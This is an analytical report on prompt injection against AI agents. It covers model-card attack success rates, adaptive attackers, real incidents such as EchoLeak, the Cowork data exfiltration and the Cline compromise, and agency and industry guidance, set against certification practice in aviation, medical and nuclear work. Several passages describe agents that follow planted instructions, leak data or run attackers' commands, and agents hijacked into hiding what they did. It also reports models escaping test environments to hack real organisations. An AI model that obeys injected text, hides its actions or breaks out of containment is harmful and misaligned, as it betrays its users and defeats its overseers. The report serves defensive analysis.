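*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that persuade a model to give forbidden help). Some defences reworded the prompt, while others retrained the model or filtered its input. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

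Nasr and colleagues then attacked each defence with programs that proposed an attack, measured how close it came to working, and used the result to improve the next one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held a competition in which over 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand, and the people did better than the programs. The original near-zero figures were accurate for the attacks the inventors had tried, but they were little guide to how the defences would perform against an adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and changes the attack to defeat it.

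Anthropic cites the study in its Opus 5 card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It therefore supplements the Gray Swan benchmark with attackers that improve through practice.

### Opus 5 against attackers that learn

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, machine learning and advice from human experts. Shade makes 200 attempts on each scenario. For browser use, Anthropic built its own test from attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts in each environment.

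Anthropic reports results with and without additional safeguards. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards are "probes" that check each tool call's result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguard is Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a second check that can block a dangerous action. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, which means the model reasons before it acts. Brackets show the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

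| Test of Opus 5 | Scenarios | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 40 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use, July | 14 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser, July | 129 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Coding, September | 40 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) |
| Computer use, September | 14 | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) |
| Browser, September | 110 | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 40 | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |

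The July results were much better than those for Opus 4.8. In the browser, 31.5% of attacks on the older model had succeeded, with successes in 81 of 129 environments. Auto mode cut that rate to one success in 1,290 attempts, so in this test the safeguards around the model made more difference than the change of model.

More capable models were not always safer. Claude Mythos 5 was stronger than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws. Shade's success rate against it was 0.45% in coding but 29.7% in the browser. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest browser rate without safeguards, at 0.93%. A buyer therefore cannot infer a model's resistance in one setting from its resistance in another, or assume that the most capable model will be resistant.

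#### How a safeguard made coding agents easier to attack

Opus 5's attack success rate in the original coding test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Anthropic attributes its models' differences in the September test almost entirely to another safety feature, a classifier that screens requests to stop people from using its newest models for hacking. Requests that the classifier flags go to Opus 4.8, which is less capable but also easier to hijack. Anthropic left this feature on during the September tests, as it is for customers, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

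The effect on Fable 5.1 was even larger. In the same coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier did not choose requests at random, and the attacks it diverted may have been more dangerous than the ones it let through, so this result does not show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack.

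A company that deploys a coding agent needs the result for the whole product, including any substitute model, because a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of the successful attacks.

Anthropic also corrected a mistake in its earlier results. A default setting had changed, so the models were thinking in some runs that Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking". In the computer-use test, the corrected rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, about nine times the published 0.39%. A buyer reading the July card could not have noticed the mistake.

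#### A stronger version of the same attacker

The 91% figure comes from a new version of Shade that Gray Swan trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Against Opus 5, it succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios. The probes reduced its success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

| Model, with thinking | Without probes | With probes |
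|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic regards this as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to succeed as often. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and allowed it 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught. The coding test also ran without the second check in Claude Code's auto mode, which might have blocked some of the harmful commands.

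These are good reasons not to read 91% as a forecast, but they apply less to a popular coding agent. An attacker can subscribe to it and make 199 practice attempts before trying the attack on a real victim. A company's own accounts-payable agent is harder to practice against because outsiders do not know its instructions or tools.

Anthropic's tests may also be too easy in one respect. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, and Anthropic's September browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence they tested. Anthropic used to report on a live competition in which people attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

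Nor do these tests measure separately how well a model resists false claims of approval, like those in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment.

### What other developers report

OpenAI's main internal test uses GPT-Red, a model that it trained to find successful attacks. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, so a low rate may partly reflect the model's familiarity with this attacker's style. Astra also improved greatly on the Gray Swan test, and that result is better evidence because people outside OpenAI wrote the attacks.

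The two tests can rank models in opposite orders, so a buyer's choice could depend on which results they saw. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, the attack success rate was lowest for Luna (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). On Gray Swan's July benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was lowest for Sol (20.0%), followed by Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 by August, which may account for some of the difference.

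Another OpenAI test, designed to study communication between agents, produced a much higher rate. Researchers gave an agent a browsing task and placed a simulated message board where the agent would find it. Messages on the board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but it shows how much the same model's results can change with the scenario.

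Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. VentureBeat noted that the Opus 4.8 card was unusual in giving separate results for each surface. OpenAI's Astra card gives one Gray Swan figure for coding, tool use and computer use combined, and its average for GPT-Red isn't broken down either. The figures above for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark come from Anthropic, which competes with both Google and Meta.

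Someone buying an invoice agent can see from Fable 5.1's card that tool use did better than computer use, and how much the safeguards add in some settings. Astra's card gives a single number for a mixture of jobs, most of which the agent will never do. Neither card covers the finished invoice agent, whose own instructions, tools and approval steps could make an attack easier or harder.

### Attacks on products in use

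Most public cases outside the laboratory are demonstrations by researchers who then told the company concerned. One of the best known is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused the assistant to leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

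In a similar case in early 2026, PromptArmor, another security company, showed that an injection could take private data out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a restricted environment that blocked most outside connections but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, and the data left through one of these. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Opus 4.5 had been the most resistant of the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition, but its resistance did not protect users from the gap in Cowork's network restrictions.

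Cline, which makes a coding agent, had assigned another AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its public code repository. That agent could run commands on a system from which an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a warning about the weakness. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Khan said that another person had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline.

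People downloaded the altered program about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on their computers without their permission. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, so the damage was small compared with what the thief could have done with the same access, such as distributing a program that stole passwords. The case also shows that an injection can harm people who never used the hijacked agent, since the victims had only installed an update.

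There is less evidence about how often criminals attempt such attacks. Google researchers searched a large public archive of web pages for injections (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Much of what they found was harmless, such as jokes and attempts to make AI systems recommend a business. The malicious examples were mostly unsophisticated, but they became more common between November 2025 and February 2026. This search could not find injections in private email, which is the main way to reach an accounts-payable agent.

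Laboratory success rates alone cannot be used to estimate how many companies will suffer an attack. That estimate requires the number of attempts on real agents as well as the share that succeed, and nobody has published a reliable count of attempts. Even a low success rate could produce many victims if attackers send millions of emails.

Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition had to make the agent conceal what it had done, and they did so thousands of times. A company would probably discover that its invoice agent had paid a thief, because the supplier who never received the payment would eventually complain. If the agent sent a copy of the supplier list to a competitor, it would still pay the invoices on time, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

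## What do security agencies and industry rules already assume about agents?

Government security agencies have advised caution without waiting for reliable figures on attacks. During 2026 they told organisations to expect trouble from agents and to limit what agents can do, and one research institute advised against using many agents at all. Over the same months, Anthropic let its coding agent take more actions without a person's approval. Companies can ignore the advice without penalty, but parts of it already resemble a presumption of vulnerability.

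### What six agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the official text closest to a presumption of vulnerability. National cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote it with two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Five months earlier, the UK's NCSC had warned that prompt injection might never have a complete fix.

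The six agencies write that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems ..." and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment of risk over efficiency. As under a presumption of vulnerability, uncertainty about an agent is a reason for caution. But the agencies' assumption is broader, because an agent can behave unexpectedly without an attacker, even if it reads only trusted text. They give the example of an agent that switches off security updates to avoid restarts because its job is to keep a system running.

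The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the accounts-payable agent. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts to speed up approvals, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's identity, so the logs look normal and staff are slow to notice. The agencies class this as a confused deputy. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss even if the attacker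 had fully controlled the agent.

The agencies therefore recommend giving an agent few permissions at first and expanding its access and independence in phases. The company should evaluate the agent continuously and remove permissions if it fails. A person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. When the agent is unsure, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

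The guidance draws on all three strengths of the presumption. Assuming unexpected behaviour is the mildest, because it only affects how engineers plan. Phased deployment withholds privileges until experience supports granting them. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks amounts to refusing deployment for everything else, but the agencies let each organisation decide which tasks are low-risk. They suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. One finance department might decide that no payment qualifies, while another might let its agent pay any invoice under £500.

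The agencies do not say what evidence would end their assumption. They give no maximum attack success rate, no standard an agent could meet, and no body that would declare the field mature. As with Meta's Rule of Two, the condition for ending the assumption concerns the whole field rather than any one product, so a vendor that proved its agent unusually secure would still have to wait for general practices and standards to improve.

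The agencies also write that evaluations of agents can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real deployments. In their view, these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Yet their phased approach relies on continuous evaluation to decide when an agent may have more access, which is hard to fully reconcile with these doubts. Evaluation may reveal failures well enough to justify taking access away without being reliable enough to justify granting much more. A company that took both positions seriously would expand an agent's access mainly where it could undo the agent's mistakes.

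### A case against deployment

In *Friendly Fire* (2026), a brief from the AI Now Institute, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on checking someone else's code for security problems, a use that vendors often advertise. Instructions planted in the code under review led the agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, and the products' existing protections did not prevent it.

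Milanov and Khlaaf advise against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, which include the agent's host computer, its configuration files and remote services. Their warning also applies to agents whose output informs decisions about security or safety, or feeds an automated process that does not clean it first. It therefore includes some agents that have no credentials and would not be covered agents.

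Milanov and Khlaaf hold the strongest version of the presumption, and vendors would have little chance of rebutting it. Like David C of the NCSC, they attribute the weakness to the design of language models, so a good test result would not answer their objection. They ask governments to reconsider using agents for cyber defence until someone can fully account for the risks. A deployer could satisfy them by removing the untrusted input or the dangerous access, but many agents need both to do their jobs.

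The demonstration is good evidence that such attacks can defeat the protections in major products, but it does not establish how often they would succeed. The advice also depends on the claim that deployers will struggle to compensate for the model's weakness with controls around it. That is plausible for an agent that can run any command on a programmer's machine, because a hijacked agent can do almost anything the programmer can. It is less convincing for an accounts-payable agent if the payment system blocks payments to any bank account that a person has not confirmed.

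Milanov and Khlaaf also disagree with the six agencies' reliance on human approval for high-impact actions. They argue that people working under time pressure trust the machine too much and tire of approval prompts, so they cannot intervene meaningfully.

### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum gives milder advice in its June brief. It suggests that keeping an agent from having all three properties of Willison's lethal trifecta "may be beneficial" for higher-risk uses, and asks deployers to weigh such limits against usability. For an email agent, the Forum lists three possible limits: letting it read only mail from trusted senders, restricting which parts of the inbox it can reach, or letting it write only to approved recipients. Any of these would reduce the danger of a leak, and the deployer can pick the one that interferes least with the work.

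The six agencies confine agents to low-risk tasks, but the Forum accepts that skilled and risk-tolerant users may be better placed to use them for sensitive or high-stakes ones. The Forum's members develop the models that agents run on, so they have a commercial reason to prefer this flexibility. But deployers differ in skill, so a single rule would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

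The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the agencies on technical matters. It holds that security should not rely on detecting injections alone, and it values deterministic controls. These are restrictions that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that no text given to the model can change. An engineer who accepted the mildest version of the presumption would plan the same way. The Forum also notes that many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing, and it warns that some approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight because users click through them.

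The Forum divides responsibility for security among model developers, deployers, tool providers, the sites an agent visits, and users. This reflects who can fix which problem, but it doesn't determine who has to prove that the finished agent is secure. A model's developer can test the model but may not know what tools a customer will connect, while the customer knows the tools but may lack the skill to test its own system by attacking it. If each expects the other to have tested the finished agent, nobody has evidence about whether it is secure.

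The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) published a list of the top ten risks for agent applications in December 2025. The Forum cites it as one of several efforts to establish common practices. The six agencies include it in their further resources and recommend OWASP's work on generative AI for threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system. A company can use such a list to decide what to check before deployment, but the list has no rule for whether an agent may run when the checks are inconclusive, so any default it implies is weak.

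### Precautions against agents that break out

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA issued advice about a different danger in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies' ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

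NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They treat a prompt injection as an instruction, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The accounts-payable agent could cause a control incident by renewing a software contract on its own initiative, against the company's rules. A payment it made to a thief because of invisible text in an invoice would not count.

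The precautions would help in both cases. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop it quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell them to design security expecting agents to often find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes. This means assuming that the agent may search for a way out by itself, which is a more demanding assumption than that it may believe a fraudulent email.

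One practice places the burden of proof on the operator, who should verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting the agent resume. This is the strongest version of the presumption, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and they warn against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, the president of the model-testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading companies now rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring when they test models, because of the volume of data.

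The table applies each position to the accounts-payable agent.

| Source | Strength of the presumption | What the agent could probably do | What would relax the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six agencies | Withhold privileges, and refuse sensitive tasks | Draft payments for a person to release | Mature practices, evaluations and standards |
| AI Now Institute | Refuse deployment | Nothing, while it reads outsiders' email and can reach the accounting system | Removing the untrusted input or the access |
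| Frontier Model Forum | Assume compromise, and withhold some privileges in higher-risk uses | Pay invoices, within limits the company chooses | The company's own judgement of risk and usability |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Assume misbehaviour | Pay invoices, with no more access than the task needs | After an incident, verified containment |

None of these positions includes a test that a vendor could pass to have the limits relaxed. A rebuttable presumption would need such a test or some other agreed form of evidence.

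### Coding agents now ask for less approval

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file change and every command it ran. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described these default settings as "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions now start in this mode by default in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can set a different default for their organisation.

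Anthropic's main reason for making auto mode the default in Claude Code is that people had stopped reading the permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March. By August it was 97%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on the change. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to consider. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written rules approving commands in advance, and nearly half of those who had let the agent run practically anything.

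The company also compared people directly with the classifier in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. Wallstreetcn adds that auto mode caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught just 6 that auto mode had missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Testers also became less careful over time, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

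Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the kind of work they were doing may explain part of the difference.

For prompt injection, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites the test in which all 720 attempts failed. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test gives little information about how much protection auto mode adds. It also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker studied auto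 mode and adapted to it. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with its Auto-review mode on.

Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download supposedly necessary files, which are actually malicious, before running its tests. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch this, because the request looks like a normal part of the work. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

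Anthropic compared auto mode with what its users were doing, which was approving nearly everything or turning the checks off, while the six agencies ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the task. Auto mode can therefore be safer than what users were doing and still leave too much risk for a given task. A strict default that interrupts people too often may lead to the same workarounds and leave them with less protection than a looser one they are willing to keep.

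Anthropic's decision resembles the rebuttal of a presumption in form. The company began with a restrictive setting, gathered evidence and relaxed the setting for one product. But it also chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged that its own product had met it.

Anthropic does not claim to have removed the risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its documentation lists manual approval as the best mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, such as the kind of code in Milanov and Khlaaf's demonstration. A company that follows this advice will need to keep approval prompts few enough for its reviewers to read them.

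## How do safety-critical industries place the burden of proof?

Companies that build aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors have to show that a system is acceptably safe before anyone relies on it. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the system stays out of use. A presumption of vulnerability would apply the same rule to AI agents. These industries have spent decades working out how much evidence is enough, and much of their reasoning suits agents. But engineers developed most of it for accidental failures, and an agent's owner also has to plan for deliberate attacks.

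### Medical software starts in the strictest class

IEC 62304 is an international standard for medical device software, such as the program that runs an infusion pump. The manufacturer puts the software in one of three classes according to the worst harm it could contribute to. Class A software cannot injure anyone, Class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C software could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes require more design work, testing and documentation. Until the manufacturer assigns a class, the Class C requirements apply.

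The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure wherever a failure could create a hazard, because experts had no agreed way to estimate the true probability. A motor wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake has no effect until the right circumstances arise, and then it causes a failure every time. A manufacturer therefore could not get a lower safety class by arguing that its software was unlikely to fail, but it could get one by adding hardware that limited the harm, such as a valve that caps the flow of a drug regardless of the software's commands.

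The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, amended it in 2015. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) describes the new classification as including a "risk-based approach". The amendment deleted the 100% sentence, but IEC (2015) keeps the assumption by advising manufacturers to set the probability of a software failure to 1. The amendment also widened the range of controls that can lower a class. Besides hardware, these now include independent software systems, hospital procedures and other measures outside the software. If these measures make the remaining risk acceptable, software that started in Class C can move straight to Class A.

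Specialists disagree about when manufacturers must assume that software will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, holds that the assumption applies only when choosing a safety class, and that manufacturers may use realistic probabilities when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. It argues that a single successful test disproves a 100% failure rate, and that a program with no hardware around it would almost never have an acceptable risk if manufacturers assumed it would fail. The standard's explanatory annex seems stricter, since IEC writes there that the probability of a software failure cannot be considered when estimating the risk of a hazardous situation.

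The annex makes an exception for older software already on the market. The manufacturer may replace the default of 1 with an estimate of how often the software fails, if records from real use allow one. It then has to consider whether later changes to the software make those records invalid. This exception makes the default close to a rebuttable presumption.

### Classifying the accounts-payable agent

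A company could apply the same reasoning to its accounts-payable agent. IEC's classes concern injury, so the company would first have to redefine them to cover losses of money and data. Class C might cover losses that could threaten the business, Class B losses it could absorb, and Class A little or no loss.

The company would then assume that a prompt injection succeeds and that the model requests whatever the attacker wants. The model's resistance to injection would not affect the agent's class at this step. Claude Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, but an agent built on either model would start in Class C because a successful attacker could do the same damage.

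Next, the company would list what a hijacked agent could do and count only controls outside the agent as safeguards. The table shows how this might work.

| What a hijacked agent could do | Class at first | Control outside the agent | Class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay all open invoices to a thief | C | The payment system accepts only bank accounts that a clerk has confirmed by telephone | A, if the clerks really make the calls |
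| Pay a supplier twice | B | The accounting system rejects a second payment for the same order | A |
| Pay an inflated invoice | B | The accounting system compares the amount with the order | A |
| Email the supplier list to an outsider | B | The mail server delivers only to addresses on file | B, because a thief may control a supplier's mailbox |

The agent as a whole takes the highest remaining class, which is B. The company could do the extra work that Class B requires, or it could have a person send the emails. Either way, the company now depends heavily on the payment system, whose failure could let the thief's payment through. That system needs its own class and evidence, but it is ordinary software that enforces a simple rule, so engineers know how to test it.

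IEC accepts an independent software system as an external control, but a second language model that checks the agent's actions may not qualify. Although it would be a separate program, it might accept the same false claim if it reads the same invoice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) recounts an experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than expected. The telephone call is a better control because it brings in information that the attacker did not write.

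The Johner Institute's objection also applies to agents. An assistant that runs an executive's inbox mostly reads and writes messages, so it has few external controls. If its owner assumes that every prompt injection succeeds, the assistant will probably stay in a high-risk class whatever its vendor does. The assumption works well when ordinary software can check the important action, but otherwise it comes close to a ban.

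### Aircraft makers must show that the worst failures are the rarest

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains one way to comply with section 25.1309, the regulation that covers systems on large aircraft. The manufacturer must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. It must also show that combinations of failures are improbable enough for the severity of their results.

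The table gives the highest average probability that the FAA's guidance allows for each severity. The last two columns come from DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, whose levels follow the same scale. The number of objectives is from the 1992 version, DO-178B, and is taken from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

| Worst result of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
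|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: a large reduction in safety margins, or a few serious injuries or deaths | About 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major: a significant reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor: a slight reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
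| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Rushby explains the arithmetic behind the figure of one in a billion. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the manufacturer wants none of them to happen in that time, each failure can have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour. The FAA treats such numbers as an aid to engineering judgement, and a design that meets them does not automatically pass.

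Software has no such number. Under the current version of the standard, DO-178C, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", as quoted by Daniels and Tudor. Instead, the developer must show that it did certain work, such as reviewing the requirements, tracing each one to the code and testing the result. At the higher levels, someone independent of the developers must do some of the checking. The FAA accepts evidence about the development process because testing every state of a complex system may be impossible.

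It is not obvious why this works, because more checking gives more evidence that the code matches its requirements, while the aircraft needs software that rarely fails. Rushby describes one way to connect the two. More checking raises the probability that the software has no dangerous mistakes, and software without mistakes never fails, however long it runs.

There is little public evidence on whether the software standard DO-178B explains aviation's good safety record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) notes that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because of a software failure, but that nobody had published data on why. One study of aviation software found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. Rushby gives several possible reasons for the record besides the standard. Investigators examine every accident and publish what they learn,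 a small number of experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft designs change slowly. Requiring the same paperwork for AI agents would not reproduce these conditions.

### Nuclear operators argue their own case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives operators more freedom over their evidence. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, most licence conditions set goals and leave the arrangements to the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for safety at the site. The dutyholder writes and owns a safety case, in which it has to show how it achieves and maintains nuclear safety.

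A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assurance case does the same for other properties, such as security. For the accounts-payable agent, the main claim might be that no email can cause a payment to an unconfirmed bank account. The argument would be that the payment system checks every account against a list the agent cannot edit, and the evidence would include the system's settings and the results of attempts to bypass them. Setting out the steps lets readers who doubt the claim see which one to challenge.

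*Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes two kinds of evidence for computer systems that protect nuclear plants. The developer must show excellent work at every stage of production, and independent assessors must then examine the finished system using different methods. The assessors may therefore find weaknesses that the developer's methods tend to miss.

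Standards such as DO-178C also contain an argument, but only implicitly. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon reconstructed it in *Explicate ’78* (2018) and found that it depends on a separate safety process and on software developers receiving correct requirements. If those requirements are dangerous, developers can meet every objective in the standard and still produce dangerous software.

Rushby thinks a fixed standard suits passenger aircraft partly because they are all fundamentally similar, and may suit medical devices less well because they vary so much. Agents vary even more. An invoice agent, a coding agent and an inbox assistant have different tools and different worst outcomes, so a single checklist would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others. A safety case can be tailored to the particular system, and Rushby expects it to leave more room for new methods.

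A poor safety argument can look like a good one. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those preparing its safety case were supposed to prove the Nimrod was safe but had assumed it was, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger.

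Safety cases can also grow until nobody uses them. In June 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides with a single shorter one, partly to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents for running a site (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

### Attackers do not fail at random

These methods mostly estimate how often something will go wrong by chance. If two controls each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together about once in a million uses, and adding a third can make the probability very low. But an attacker who has found a way past both controls can make them fail together every time.

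Daniels and Tudor give an example that shows why a good record is little evidence of how a system will withstand deliberate attack. A program that mishandles leap years could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. In ordinary use, the fault appears for one day in four years, but an attacker who could set the program's clock would choose that day. An attacker has this kind of control over an agent because they write part of its input.

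Attackers also choose how many attempts to make. Aviation sets its limits per flight hour, and the number of hours flown doesn't depend on whether the aircraft has a weakness. The number of attacks on an agent does, because once an attack works against a popular agent, other people will copy it. A rate of one success per billion emails would therefore mean little, even if a vendor could measure it.

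Another difficulty is that AI agents change often. Daniels and Tudor stress that a reliability claim based on testing holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same pattern of use. This limit is manageable in aviation because new generations of aircraft appear 10 or 20 years apart, and by Rushby's account the industry took 20 years to replace DO-178B with DO-178C. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. An agent's task can also change from one hour to the next, because its user can ask for something new.

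Certification seems to work for aircraft, trains and nuclear power, but in *Explaining Certification*, Rushby thinks it is worth knowing how and why it works before extending it to other areas, such as security. Regulators have nonetheless extended it to security, and their security rules differ from the safety rules in ways that matter for agents.

### How security rules deal with attackers

For deliberate attacks, aviation kept its severity scale but dropped the failure rates. RTCA, the body behind DO-178C, also publishes DO-326A, a process for protecting aircraft against what RTCA calls intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The manufacturer assesses how an attack could affect safety, how severe the result would be, and how hard the attack would be given the aircraft's defences. It does not estimate how often attackers will try. Europe's aviation regulator added a matching requirement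 to its certification rules for large aircraft in 2020.

The word "unauthorised" shows a limit of this approach. An aircraft designer can separate the passengers' Wi-Fi from the flight controls, so an attacker has to cross a boundary to reach them. A thief can email a forged invoice to an agent without crossing one, because the company set up the agent to read email from outsiders. The agent's designer therefore has to put the boundary between reading the invoice and paying it.

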